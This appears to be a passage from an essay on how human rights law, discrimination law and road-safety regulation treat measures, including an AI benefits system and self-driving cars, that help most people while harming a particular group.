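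The Committee has too little time to apply such a complicated test. It gets six hours to question a state about at least five years of policy. For the rich countries in the OECD, the average gap between the last two examinations was 9.7 years. Ireland began its austerity measures in 2008, but the Committee didn't examine them until 2015. A public office could replace an AI system several times in seven years.

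Individuals can also complain to the Committee if their state has accepted a separate protocol. When Warwick wrote in 2019, the Committee had decided only five such complaints on their merits, and only the Spanish case mentioned retrogression. He thought the Committee had applied the doctrine more rigorously in that case than ever before.

In 2025 Warwick sorted the versions into four models, according to how the doctrine relates to a state's other duties under the Covenant:

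- In the *Component* model, a backward step is just one way of failing in the duty to make progress.
- In the *Corollary* model, the doctrine is roughly the reverse of that duty and shares its limits.
- In the *Composite* model, it combines several duties and principles from the Covenant.
- In the *Un-Coupled* model, it is a new duty that the Covenant's articles alone can't explain.

Group C's position could depend on which reading applies. If a backward step is only a failure to make progress, the office could answer that the country has progressed, because wrongful refusals fell by 415. If the doctrine is a separate duty, the office could not answer C's complaint by pointing to overall progress. Warwick argues that the doctrine has no clear "essence", which makes it harder for courts and campaigners to use.

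### Two Portuguese judgments

Some national courts have used the rule to strike down laws. In 1979 the Portuguese parliament passed a law creating a national health service, as the constitution required, and in 1982 the government repealed most of the law by decree. The Constitutional Court annulled the repeal in 1984. It reasoned that a state with a duty to create a service also has a duty not to abolish it once it exists.

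The same court applied the rule more cautiously in 2002. Parliament had voted to replace the guaranteed minimum income with a new benefit and to raise the minimum age from 18 to 25, with some exceptions. The president asked the court to review the bill before signing it. The judges held that a ban on backward steps could apply only in extreme cases, because elections would mean little if a new majority couldn't change the policies of the old one. They still rejected the age limit, because it would have left many young adults with no other benefit to secure the minimum for a dignified life.

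The 1984 judgment was based on the step backwards, and the 2002 judgment mainly on something like a minimum core. The 2002 judgment is closer to the housing-support case, because the court refused to let one group lose its protection even though people over 25 would have kept theirs.

### A gain for most people and a loss for a few

The housing office has a better argument than a government that cuts benefits to reduce a deficit. The system would wrongly refuse 445 fewer members of A and B, who have the same right to social security as members of C. The Committee judges a backward step by reference to all Covenant rights, so the office can offer this reduction as a relevant justification.

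In 1992 Peru cut the pensions of five retired officials by about 78%. In *"Five Pensioners" v. Peru* (2003), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights found that Peru had violated their right to property, but it rejected the claim that the country had failed to develop social rights progressively. It thought progress should be measured across the population, with attention to fairness, rather than by what happened to a very small group. On this approach, the office could use its overall figures to defeat a general claim of retrogression, while a wrongly refused member of C could still win an individual case. Warwick doubts whether the UN Committee could maintain both positions.

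The United Nations report on austerity is less favourable to the office, because it also considers who loses. The High Commissioner accepts that a state with shrinking resources may have to cut some benefits for better-off people to maintain the rights of more vulnerable ones. The AI system would do the reverse, since the group that loses, C, is the poorest.

The minimum core restricts the trade further. If a person needs 9,000 euros a year to stay above it, the only eligible people below it are members of C who were refused, so avoiding refusals in A and B wouldn't reduce the number of people below the core. But keeping the caseworkers wouldn't satisfy the office's core duties either, because they already leave 100 people without the minimum.

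By these criteria, a gain for most people can help justify a loss for a few but isn't enough on its own. The proposed deployment would probably fail, because the office could both get a better total and spare group C by keeping caseworkers for that group. If no such alternative existed and every refused applicant stayed above the core, the Committee would face a harder choice, and the six matters don't specify how much weight to give the 445.

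### Advance approval in US voting law

The United States has signed the Covenant but never ratified it. For almost fifty years, however, its voting law contained a rule against backward steps with much stronger enforcement than the Covenant's. Before 1965, when a court struck down one method of keeping Black citizens from voting, officials in some southern states adopted another. Section 5 of the Voting Rights Act of 1965 therefore required places with a record of low voter participation and restrictive tests to get approval before changing any voting rule, even the location of a polling station. Approval could come from the Justice Department or a federal court in Washington, and the state or county had to prove that the change had neither the purpose nor the effect of denying or limiting the right to vote because of race.

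The Supreme Court had to decide what to measure this effect against. In the early 1970s, Black residents made up about 45% of the population of New Orleans and 35% of its registered voters. Five of the seven city councillors represented districts. Under the 1961 map, none of these districts had a clear Black majority among registered voters, and no Black candidate had won a seat. The city's new map would give Black voters a majority in one district. A lower court refused to approve it because Black residents' share of the population suggested that they should be able to elect more than one councillor.

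In *Beer v. United States* (1976), the Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to three, holding that Section 5 was meant to prevent a "retrogression" in the position of racial minorities. The new map gave them one district where the old map had given them none, so it passed unless it violated the Constitution.

The bad baseline mattered even more in a 2000 case about a school board in Bossier Parish, Louisiana. Neither the old map nor the new one had a majority-Black district. The Court held that Section 5 did not forbid such a map even if officials had drawn it with a discriminatory purpose, as long as they did not intend to make things worse than before.

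In *Georgia v. Ashcroft* (2003), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a state could offset minority voters' losses in particular districts with gains across the whole redistricting plan. Georgia had moved Black voters out of some state senate districts where they were a large majority and into districts where they might influence the result. In three districts, their share of the voting-age population fell from between 55% and 62% to just over 50%. Ten of the eleven Black senators supported the plan, which they hoped would help their party keep its majority.

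Congress rejected this approach in 2006 by amending Section 5 to forbid any change that diminished the ability of minority citizens "to elect their preferred candidates of choice". A state could no longer trade that ability for vaguer influence elsewhere. Congress also reversed the Bossier Parish decision, so a discriminatory purpose was enough to block a change. It kept the basic test of comparing a change with the old arrangement.

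Advance approval largely ended with *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013). The Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down the formula that determined which places needed approval, because the formula relied on data from the 1960s and early 1970s. Section 5 remains in the Act, but without a formula it applies almost nowhere, and Congress has not passed a new one.

The judges disagreed about what a low rejection rate proves. Chief Justice Roberts noted that the Justice Department had objected to 14.2% of proposed changes in the first decade but only 0.16% in the last decade before the 2006 renewal, and he took this as a sign that conditions had improved. Justice Ginsburg replied that dropping the requirement because it was working was like throwing away an umbrella in a rainstorm because you aren't getting wet. The same disagreement could arise over any deployment gate that rarely rejects a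 system, since developers might avoid proposing harmful systems even without the gate, or only because of it.

Texas shows how much the timing matters. In 2012 a federal court refused to approve the state's new voter identification law because Texas had not shown that the law would leave minority voters no worse off. Within hours of the *Shelby County* decision, Texas announced it would enforce the law. Opponents then had to sue and prove the harm themselves. A federal appeals court agreed in 2016 that the law had a discriminatory effect, but by then Texas had used it in several elections.

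People who sue after a change rely mainly on Section 2, which applies nationwide and compares minority voters' opportunities with those of "other members of the electorate", not with their own position before the change. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court narrowed Section 2 by six votes to three. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026) explains that challengers to an electoral map now need evidence that supports a strong inference of intentional racial discrimination. If the state could have drawn the map for party advantage, challengers have to rule that explanation out. Justice Kagan wrote in dissent that proving a racial motive is "nearly impossible". Warwick thinks the same about proving that a government meant to make people's rights worse.

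A month after the ruling, Louisiana adopted a map that eliminated a majority-Black district (PBS News, *Louisiana passes new congressional map to eliminate majority-Black district*, 2026). Before 2013, the state would have needed federal approval first. Even then, the loss of the district might not have counted as a backward step, because the Supreme Court had held in 1997 that an unconstitutional map could not serve as the baseline, and in *Callais* it found the map with that district unconstitutional. State voting rights acts are now among the few protections left for minority voters, according to *The Supreme Court has left limited alternatives for protecting minority voting rights* (Wang, 2026).

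If the housing office had needed advance approval under a rule like Section 5, it would have had to show that C's refusal rate would not rise. Its own figures showed that the rate would rise, so the system would have been rejected before it refused anyone. The same rule would have approved a system that refused 20% of C, however low the rates in A and B fell, because the caseworkers already refused 20%. The Covenant is far worse enforced but better designed, because it requires more than avoiding backward steps. A state that holds C's rate at 20% must still move towards full enjoyment of the right "as expeditiously and effectively as possible", and secure the minimum core for the 100 people its caseworkers already turn away.

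## Other conditions human rights law sets when a measure harms a minority

The rule against backward steps concerns whether a group is worse off than it was before. Human rights courts more often ask whether a state can justify the burden a measure places on people, and in a few situations they accept no justification. Some of their tests could count against the housing office's system even if C's refusal rate had stayed at 20%.

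### Proportionality and the excessive burden

The proportionality test has four steps: a measure must have a legitimate aim, help to achieve it, be no harsher than necessary, and strike a fair balance between the public's gain and the individual's loss. The housing office passes the first two steps, since it wants fewer wrongful refusals and would get 415 fewer. It fails the third if it could use the system for A and B and keep caseworkers for C. If it can't do that, the decision depends on the fair balance.

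The leading European judgment on that balance, *Sporrong and Lönnroth v. Sweden* (1982), concerns two properties in Stockholm. The Swedish government gave the city permits to expropriate them. The city never used the permits, but they stayed in force for 23 years in one case and eight in the other, and bans on construction lasted even longer. The owners couldn't build, and would have had trouble selling. The European Court of Human Rights held by ten votes to nine that Sweden had violated their right to property.

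The Court accepted that a large city needs to plan and gave Sweden wide discretion over how to do so. It objected that the owners bore "an individual and excessive burden". That burden could have been legitimate only if the owners had been able to seek shorter time limits or claim compensation, and Swedish law allowed neither. Because the fault lay in the owners' legal position, the Court did not first ask how much money they had lost.

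This requires more than the Kaldor–Hicks test does, because the person who bears the burden must have a real way to get it reduced or be compensated for it.

A later case is closer to the housing office's. Hungary stopped a woman's disability pension after reassessing her health by a new method. A further assessment found her disabled enough to qualify again, but a new law required 1,095 days of insurance cover and she had 947. In *Béláné Nagy v. Hungary* (2016), the Court held by nine votes to eight that she bore an excessive individual burden. Hungary was entitled to reform its pensions, but she had lost her entire pension rather than a reasonable part of it, and the reform had no transitional arrangement for people like her.

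A wrongly refused member of C also loses the whole benefit. Unlike the Hungarian woman, this person still meets the legal conditions, so an appeal could restore the full amount. The office's case would therefore depend heavily on how quickly appeals work and how many eligible people use them. The office could not be confident of the result, because one vote decided each of these judgments.

### Indirect discrimination and the use of statistics

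*Indirect discrimination* occurs when a rule or practice that applies to everyone alike puts a particular group at a disadvantage without good justification, whether or not anyone intended it. It is the most natural legal complaint against an AI system because a model can fail a group that its developers never thought about.

*D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007) established how such a complaint can succeed in Europe. Eighteen Roma children from Ostrava had gone to special schools for pupils with learning disabilities, which taught a much simpler curriculum. No law mentioned the Roma, and psychologists had given these children the same tests as all the other children they examined. But according to a survey of head teachers, 50.3% of Roma pupils in Ostrava were in special schools, compared with 1.8% of other pupils.

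The European Court of Human Rights decided the case in three steps:

1. Statistics that appear "reliable and significant" on critical examination are enough to create a presumption of discrimination.
2. The burden of proof then moves to the state, which must show that the difference results from objective factors unrelated to ethnic origin.
3. If the state can't show this, it loses, whatever its officials intended.

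The Czech government complained that the survey reflected the head teachers' opinions. The Court conceded that the figures might not be entirely reliable, but the government had no figures of its own, and other reports confirmed the general trend. If an office never measures its errors by group, a court may likewise accept someone else's rough estimate.

The Court rejected the government's main justification, the tests, because there was at least a danger that they were biased. The Czech authorities had acknowledged that the tests were designed for the majority population, and that Roma children of average or above-average intellect often ended up in special schools because of them. Developers could face the same objection if they trained a model mostly on applicants from A and then applied it to C.

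The Court found that the system harmed the Roma community disproportionately, so it saw no need to examine the 18 children's individual cases. The same approach would help members of C a great deal, because perhaps none of them could prove that a caseworker would have approved their application. The Court awarded each child 4,000 euros. Four of the 17 judges dissented, and one, Boštjan Zupančič, objected that the Czech Republic would have escaped blame if it had treated the children's difficulties with "benign neglect".

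The ruling would not automatically protect C. The Court interprets justifications "as strictly as possible" when a difference is based on race, colour or ethnic origin, but usually gives states more discretion when it is based on wealth. The office would have great difficulty defending a refusal rate of 26% for C against 5% for A if most of C's members were Roma, but would have a better chance if they were only poor.

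The comparison is also between groups, not between past and present. The caseworkers already refused C twice as often as A, so C might have had grounds for complaint before anyone proposed an AI system. The office could also remove the disparity by refusing A more often instead of refusing C less often.

### Consent when a way of life is at stake

Indigenous and tribal peoples have stronger protection, because a project can destroy the economy and culture of a whole community. Ángela Poma Poma raised llamas and alpacas in the Peruvian highlands, as her Aymara community had done for generations. Through the 1990s, a state project diverted groundwater from the area to the coast around the city of Tacna. She said that 10,000 hectares of pasture deteriorated, thousands of animals died and people had to leave. Peru did not dispute this but argued that the wells were legal and that drinking water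 for the public had priority.

In *Poma Poma v. Peru* (2009), the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty on civil and political rights, found that Peru had violated Poma Poma's right to enjoy her culture. A state may promote economic development, and a project with only a limited effect on a minority's livelihood can be lawful. If a project substantially interferes with a minority's culturally important economic activities, the minority's members must have taken an effective part in the decision and must continue to benefit from their traditional economy. The Committee held that effective participation requires "free, prior and informed consent", not mere consultation. The project must also be proportionate, so that it doesn't endanger the community's survival.

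Peru had consulted nobody, commissioned no independent study and done nothing to limit the damage. The Committee did not count the city residents who gained drinking water, though their number might have been decisive under a test of total benefit.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights had set similar conditions two years earlier, in *Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2007). The Saramaka are a tribal people in Suriname, descended from Africans who escaped slavery. Suriname had let companies cut timber and look for minerals on land that the Saramaka had used for centuries, and claimed to own everything under the soil. The court held that the state could restrict the Saramaka's property rights by a law that was necessary and proportionate and had a legitimate aim, as long as the restriction did not deny their survival as a people.

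To make sure of this, the state has to let the Saramaka take part in planning, according to their own customs and from an early stage. It must give them a reasonable share of the benefits, and it may not issue a concession until independent experts have assessed the environmental and social effects. For large projects with a major impact on their territory, the state also needs the Saramaka's free, prior and informed consent.

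Suriname did not comply with the judgment for many years. In a later order, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights noted that the Saramaka still had no legal title to their land, and warned that granting new concessions without their consent and a prior assessment would directly violate the judgment. The environmental campaign group Both ENDS reports in *Ten years after ground-breaking ruling the Saramaka are still fighting* that the government kept issuing concessions without seeking their consent and gave them no share of the benefits.

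These rules wouldn't give group C a veto, because its members share a low income rather than a culture tied to land. But they could apply to other AI systems. Suppose a government lets a model allocate a region's water, and the model sends more to cities and large farms because each litre produces more income there. If that dried out an indigenous community's pastures, the state would need the community's consent, just as it would if an engineer had made the plan.

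Consent does not always excuse a measure that harms a minority. The Czech government argued that the Roma parents had agreed to the special schools. Their consent was not informed, because the pre-completed form they signed did not mention the alternatives or the simpler curriculum. The Court added that even informed consent would have made no difference, because nobody can waive the right not to suffer racial discrimination. If C were an ethnic minority, an office could not excuse a discriminatory AI system by letting members of C choose a caseworker instead.

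### Restoring people's livelihoods

Courts often become involved only after a dam or road has displaced people. The World Bank, which lends to governments for such projects, sets conditions in advance. Its resettlement standard, published with guidance as *ESS5* (2018), tells borrowers to avoid displacing people against their will if they can, and to look for designs that would displace fewer. Borrowers must pay those who still lose land or income enough to replace what they lost, and help them "improve, or at least restore" their livelihoods and living standards in real terms. The standard also covers people who have no legal right to the land they live on or use.

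The standard uses a *before* baseline: a family's income when the project begins or just before the family moves, whichever is higher. Suppose a family earns 2,000 euros a year when a dam project begins. Nobody invests in land that will soon be under water, so by the time the family moves two years later, it earns only 1,600. The borrower has to aim for 2,000, and so can't benefit from a decline that the project caused. If the family's income had instead risen to 2,300 by the time it moved, the target would be 2,300. The standard sets no target for lost growth, even if the family would have been earning 3,000 a few years later without the dam.

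The standard covers the people displaced, not the average income of their district. If it applied to the housing office, a flat payment of 360 euros to each eligible member of C would not be enough. One weakness is that it requires borrowers to *assist* people in restoring their livelihoods, but not to guarantee that they succeed.

The record under the Bank's earlier resettlement rules was poor. In March 2015, the Bank published two internal reviews, one of which it had completed almost three years before. Human Rights Watch (2015) quotes their conclusion that gaps in information pointed to "significant potential failures" in how the Bank dealt with resettlement. The reviews found that it had particularly failed the most marginalised people, including indigenous peoples and women. The World Bank (2015) admitted that it had lacked strong systems for tracking whether borrowers followed its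 policies, and promised better staffing and supervision.

A month later, ICIJ (2015), a network of investigative journalists, estimated that projects with World Bank funding had physically or economically displaced 3.4 million people over a decade. That figure includes people who lost land or income without having to move. It doesn't show how many recovered, and the Bank's own records could not show this reliably either. These failures show that when a promise is made to restore livelihoods, someone needs to check people's incomes after the move. The present standard dates from 2016, so the failures are not evidence about how well it works.

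### Trading some lives for others

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany passed a law that let the air force shoot down a passenger plane if hijackers were about to use it as a weapon. The Federal Constitutional Court struck the provision down in February 2006. It held that the state would violate the passengers' and crew's right to life and human dignity by killing them to save people on the ground, because it would be treating them as mere objects of a rescue operation for others.

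The Court held that the constitution protects the passengers' lives even if they would soon die anyway. It also thought it unrealistic to assume that people consent to being shot down when they board a plane. The dignity objection did not apply to a plane with only attackers on board, because they are responsible for the danger and could end it. The number of people on the ground did not change the result.

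This reasoning need not extend to every policy that causes some deaths and prevents more. If it did, it would forbid a great deal. A vaccination programme may kill a few people through rare reactions, but the state does not protect the rest by killing them. The programme would work just as well if nobody had a reaction, and beforehand it lowers almost everyone's risk. In the aviation case, the state would have had to aim at a particular plane and the people in it.

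The same court had already accepted some statistical risk in 1978, when it ruled on a law that allowed a new type of nuclear reactor at Kalkar. It reasoned that demanding absolute safety would rule out almost any state approval of technology, so citizens have to bear the small risks that remain after the state has taken every precaution that practical reason requires.

The 2006 judgment therefore probably would not apply to the AI health line whose mistakes caused three deaths, because the operator doesn't use those deaths to save anyone else time. The operator would still have to take reasonable precautions, and its position would be much weaker if tests had shown that the system regularly missed emergencies in one kind of patient. The judgment is more relevant to a system that selected a particular person to kill so that others would live.

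### What binds companies

Human rights treaties bind states, so the treaties behind these rulings would not bind a company that sold the housing office its software. The company could still break national laws on discrimination or data protection, or breach its contract. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, every company should respect human rights wherever it operates, even where national law is weak. The principles are not binding in themselves, although France and the European Union have made parts of them binding on some large companies.

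The official commentary on Principle 11 says that a company may also choose to support and promote human rights, but that this "does not offset a failure to respect human rights". A developer could not excuse the harm to C by donating to a food bank. The rule is less clear when the same product does both the good and the harm, as the housing-support system does, because reducing refusals in A and B is part of the product's purpose rather than a separate act of charity. Still, the reduction benefits other people, and nothing in the Principles lets a company use that benefit to reduce its responsibility to C.

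A company has to try to prevent or reduce the harm its product does, and to help put right any harm it has caused, but it doesn't have to withdraw every product that harms somebody. If it can't deal with everything at once, it should start with the most severe effects, judged by how grave they are, how many people they affect and whether anyone can undo them. The number of people affected therefore helps to decide which harms come first, but a large benefit to A does not cancel the duty to C.

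The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) applies the Principles to organisations that buy and use AI. It finds that many don't know which AI systems they are using, and that states have mostly studied the damage only after it occurred. In one example, which resembles the housing-support case, Nigeria used automated criteria, such as having a mobile phone and a bank account, to select people for emergency cash payments during the Covid-19 pandemic. This may have excluded some people who needed the money.

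The Working Group recommends that states ban systems that cannot comply with human rights, and proposes an international list of prohibited uses, including mass surveillance, predictive policing and social scoring. Its complaint that current legislation sets no absolute limits is too sweeping, since its own report mentions that the EU's AI Act bans certain systems. It is fairer to say that an organisation can assess a permitted system's effects on fundamental rights, find serious harm, and face no clearly defined point at which it has to stop.

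Two other recommendations would help group C. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights wants companies and public authorities to carry the burden of proof when someone alleges harm from AI, because individuals can seldom document it. Where the risk to human rights is high, it also wants transparency about algorithms to take precedence over trade secrets. It asks companies to seek people's consent before deploying an AI system. It does not ask this of states, although it notes that people usually can't opt out of a public service.

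### Courts and algorithms

In February 2020, a Dutch court applied the fair-balance test to SyRI, an algorithmic system that combined government data such as work, tax, debt and benefit records to flag people who might be committing fraud. Authorities had used it in poor neighbourhoods. The government would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could adapt their behaviour if they knew them.

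The District Court of The Hague accepted that fighting welfare fraud is a legitimate aim. But it held that the legislation behind SyRI, the Dutch government's system for detecting such fraud, violated the right to private life, because the system was not transparent or verifiable enough to strike a fair balance between that aim and the intrusion on privacy. The court saw a risk that SyRI would discriminate against people with low incomes or an immigrant background, and could not check whether it did. The claimants did not have to prove that SyRI had made a mistake. The state did not appeal.

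Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, won a similar case in Britain that August. South Wales Police had used live facial recognition in public to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. In *Bridges v. South Wales Police*, the Court of Appeal ruled that the law left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. It also found that the police had prepared an inadequate data protection assessment and broken their equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their policies affect different groups. The court did not find that the software was biased, but the police had never checked whether it had an unacceptable racial or gender bias. The software's maker had kept the training data secret for commercial reasons, which the judges found understandable, but they ruled that this did not excuse the police.

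Bridges lost on proportionality. His lawyers argued that the court should consider the effect on everyone the cameras had scanned, not only on him. The judges replied that a negligible intrusion does not carry more weight because other people also suffer it, and that balancing is "not a question of simple multiplication". This is close to the contractualist view that small complaints should not be added together. The reasoning favoured the police here, but it would also make it harder for an office to justify one person's serious loss by adding up slight conveniences to many others.

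In two decisions in February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the country's equality body, concluded that Facebook's system for showing job advertisements discriminated by sex. Tests had shown that the system delivered advertisements for some jobs overwhelmingly to women and for others overwhelmingly to men, and Meta, which owns Facebook, could not justify the difference. The decisions extend the reasoning about statistics to a private company's algorithm, although the Institute's decisions are not binding.

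In the same month, the Court of Justice of the European Union gave a binding judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract of about ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she had a right to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles behind the result. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. An explanation could give a refused applicant the evidence needed to challenge an unfair system, though it doesn't itself stop that system.

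### The American retreat from judging by effects

US law calls indirect discrimination *disparate impact*. The Supreme Court recognised it in employment law in 1971, and Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991. Federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for hiring in 1978. They look more closely if one group's success rate is less than four fifths of the most successful group's.

By that measure, the AI system would take the housing office from above the threshold to below it. Under the caseworkers, 80% of eligible applicants in C and 90% in A get support, a ratio of 0.89. Under the system, the rates are 74% and 95%, a ratio of 0.78. If A's rate had stayed at 90%, the ratio would have been 0.82, so the office would not fall below the threshold without A's improvement.

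In April 2025, President Trump ordered the government to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The agency that enforces employment discrimination law told its staff to close their remaining disparate-impact cases by the end of September. In December, the Justice Department deleted the disparate-impact provisions from its rules for grant recipients. Private individuals had been unable to sue under those provisions since 2001, so the provisions had depended on federal enforcement.

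Supporters of the order argue that disparate impact makes unequal results look like proof of wrongdoing and pushes employers to consider race to protect themselves. The first point has some force, because groups can differ for reasons an employer didn't cause. But the law already lets an employer defend a practice that the job requires. Without a test based on effects, someone harmed by an algorithm usually has to prove intent, even though there may have been none. A rule based on intent again gives developers a reason not to measure results by group.

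The order does not repeal any statute. Workers can still sue over disparate impact, and in 2015 the Supreme Court held that people can do so under the Fair Housing Act. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man rejected for more than 100 jobs sued Workday, whose software screens applicants. In May 2025, a federal judge in California let his age discrimination claim go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. The decision was preliminary and did not settle whether the software discriminates. Private lawsuits like this are slow and depend on applicants discovering that an algorithm played a part in their rejection.

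### Justifications and floors

A *floor* here means a condition that a state or company must meet no matter how much other people gain. The table separates floors from conditions that a good enough justification can satisfy.

| Situation | Can gains for others help to justify it? | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| A heavy burden on an individual | Yes | A fair balance, usually with access to review or compensation |
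| Unequal effects on a protected group | Yes, but very rarely for race | Objective reasons unrelated to the group, and proportionate means |
| Limited harm to a minority's way of life | Yes | Participation in the decision |
| A large project on a tribal people's land | Not without consent | Consent, a share of the benefits and prior independent assessment |
| Destruction of a community's way of life | No | Its survival as a community |
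| Displacement by a World Bank project | No | Help to regain at least the earlier standard of living |
| Killing innocent people to save others (Germany) | No | The state must not do it |
| A company's failure to respect rights | Not by good deeds elsewhere | Prevention, reduction and repair of the harm |

Most of these floors protect people in special situations, none of which applies to group C. Its strongest protection is still the minimum core. Beyond that core, the office may try to justify the harm to C by pointing to the 445 refusals avoided in A and B, provided that it had no way of avoiding them without harming C, measured its errors by group, and gave refused applicants a fast appeal with full arrears. If C were an ethnic minority, those avoided refusals would be a much weaker justification. The office would have to explain why its system fails C so often, and it would not be enough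 to say that the model had learned mainly from other people's applications.

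## Self-driving cars: rules that no group of road users be put at greater risk

Regulators of self-driving cars have to decide whether fewer injuries overall can justify more injuries to cyclists or pedestrians. One influential argument is that governments should allow the cars as soon as they are slightly safer than human drivers, because more people would die while waiting for safer cars. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, made this case in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared releasing the cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In most of their simulated futures, early release saved more lives, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands.

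In the same year, an ethics commission set up by the German transport ministry proposed a standard now known as *positive risk balance*. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) quotes the commission's rule that automated cars must promise "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". If a car meets this condition, the commission accepts whatever risk engineers cannot remove. The standard ignores benefits such as shorter journeys, but it adds up harm across everyone on the road. Taken alone, it would allow a car that injured more cyclists if it spared enough drivers.

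### Does waiting cost lives?

The argument for early release assumes that releasing mediocre cars now does not delay better ones. Suppose automated cars could take over driving that kills 1,000 people a year. If cars released now are 10% safer than human drivers for five years and 50% safer for the next five, they save 3,000 lives in ten years. Waiting five years and releasing only the better cars saves 2,500, so 500 more people die.

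But suppose that after one year a terrible crash leads the government to ban the cars until the ten years are up. Early release then saves only 100 lives. Assuming the better cars could have avoided the ban, early release saves more lives on average than waiting only if the chance of a ban is below about 17%. If experience on the road lets engineers build the better cars after three years instead of five, the limit rises to about 35%.

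There is some evidence of such setbacks. In October 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Cruise suspended its service, and General Motors later stopped funding it. But its competitor Waymo kept expanding, so the example is probably too pessimistic in assuming a ban.

The argument also depends on being able to tell when a car is 10% safer. Koopman and Widen put the American death rate at about one per 74 million miles. If a company's cars had a death rate 10% lower, they would need to drive about 25 billion miles to show the difference at the usual 95% confidence level. Waymo (2026), which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, reports driving more than 4 million miles a week. At 4 million miles a week, reaching 25 billion would take about 120 years. Injuries are far more common than deaths,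 so evidence about them can be gathered sooner, but a car that causes fewer injuries does not necessarily cause fewer deaths.

A government therefore couldn't confirm a 10% reduction in deaths before releasing the cars widely. It could confirm a much larger improvement, which would strengthen the case for release but also mean waiting longer for the evidence.

### The European rule

*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), a report by 14 experts advising the European Commission, proposed a stricter standard as the first of its 20 non-binding recommendations. Under this standard, automated cars should not increase physical harm to their users or to the people around them, compared with an appropriate benchmark for conventional driving. No category of road user should face a greater risk than under that benchmark. The report's examples of categories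 are pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and vehicle passengers.

This is a Pareto constraint on groups, limited to physical safety. Cleaner air or less congestion can't compensate for more injuries, because the experts think respect for human dignity rules out such a trade. The rule also applies separately to each new model or update, so a company could not defend a dangerous new version by pointing out that its fleet had become safer overall.

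The rule can lead to more deaths overall. The engineer Noah Goodall, whom Koopman and Widen quote, imagines an automated car that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. The European rule would keep this car off the road, so 900 more people would die. Supporters of the rule can answer that the pedestrians would take on extra danger for the benefit of people in cars. They can also look for a third option, such as using the cars only on motorways until engineers have fixed the fault.

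The experts also recommend giving priority to the people most at risk. If cyclists suffer a disproportionate share of deaths for the time they spend on the road, regulators could require automated cars to behave differently around them, for example by slowing down. Slower driving might lead to more rear-end collisions, but the first recommendation would still permit it as long as passengers faced no more risk than with human drivers. Together, the two recommendations let a regulator direct more of the safety gain to cyclists without making passengers worse off than before.

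### What a "disproportionate increase" allows

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles aimed at making automated cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and British roads safer than they would be without the cars. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation published in June, proposes ten principles. The sixth is that the cars should improve road safety "for all", which includes "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users".

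The word "disproportionate" makes the British draft weaker than the European rule. Suppose automated cars would prevent 1,000 serious injuries to car occupants each year but cause 20 more to cyclists. The European rule forbids this. Under the British wording, the transport secretary could decide that the 20 extra injuries are proportionate to the 1,000 avoided, or could compare the increase with cyclists' existing risk. If human drivers seriously injure 4,000 cyclists a year, 20 more is an increase of half a percent. The draft does not specify which comparison to use, and it sets no margin of the kind used in a non-inferiority test.

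Elsewhere in the consultation, the department takes the stricter view that the overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group's safety. Deleting "disproportionate" would make the principle consistent with that view. Even then, the transport secretary would only need to have "particular regard" to the principles when authorising a car. The department was asking for comments on a draft, so the final wording may differ.

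In a second document with the same title, the Department for Transport (2026) summarises 80 responses to an earlier call for evidence. Of those who answered the question, 85% wanted a principle on equality and fairness. Many respondents thought automated cars should make every group of road users safer, not just improve average safety. The department classified none of the 65 responding organisations as a disability group.

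Under the draft, officials could also authorise a car that injures more cyclists than human drivers do, and discover this only after the injuries had happened. The department rejected a numerical safety target, mainly because early trials are too small to show whether a car meets one. Before authorising a car, officials would instead assess how it drives, including how considerate it is around children and disabled people. They would learn about actual injuries later, through annual monitoring.

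Applied to the housing office, the European rule would prohibit the AI system, as would any Pareto constraint on groups. Under the British wording, the office could argue that 30 more refusals in C are proportionate to 445 fewer in A and B. An objector could reply that C's risk rises by almost a third and C already had the highest refusal rate. The wording would leave officials to choose between these arguments.

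### What a lower total can hide

Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a law professor, consider a positive risk balance necessary but not sufficient. One of their main objections concerns *risk transfer*, the shift of danger from one group to another. In a deliberately extreme example, total deaths fall by half, but everyone the cars harm is a child getting on or off a school bus. They want no net transfer of risk to vulnerable or disadvantaged groups. Their list of such groups is much longer than the European one and includes road workers, people with impaired sight or hearing, people in distinctive ethnic clothing and people with darker skin.

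Risk can also move between generations of road users. A company might release an immature self-driving car because it expects the lessons from the car's crashes to make later cars safer. People on the road today would then bear a risk for the benefit of people in the future, although nobody knows whether or when the improvement will come.

A fair human benchmark is also hard to find. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times that on the safest. An automated car no safer than a human driver could therefore appear 80% safer if it drove only on the safest roads and its maker compared it with human drivers on the most dangerous ones. Weather, lighting and the age of the vehicle can also distort the comparison.

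The result also depends on which human drivers the automated cars are compared with. Suppose human drivers cause 100 deaths over a certain distance, and drunk drivers cause 30 of them while driving very few of the miles. An automated car that caused 80 deaths over the same distance would do better than the average driver but worse than sober drivers. The British draft asks for comparisons with drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding. This is a fairer standard for a machine that can't get drunk, but it is harder to measure because nobody records how many miles such drivers cover.

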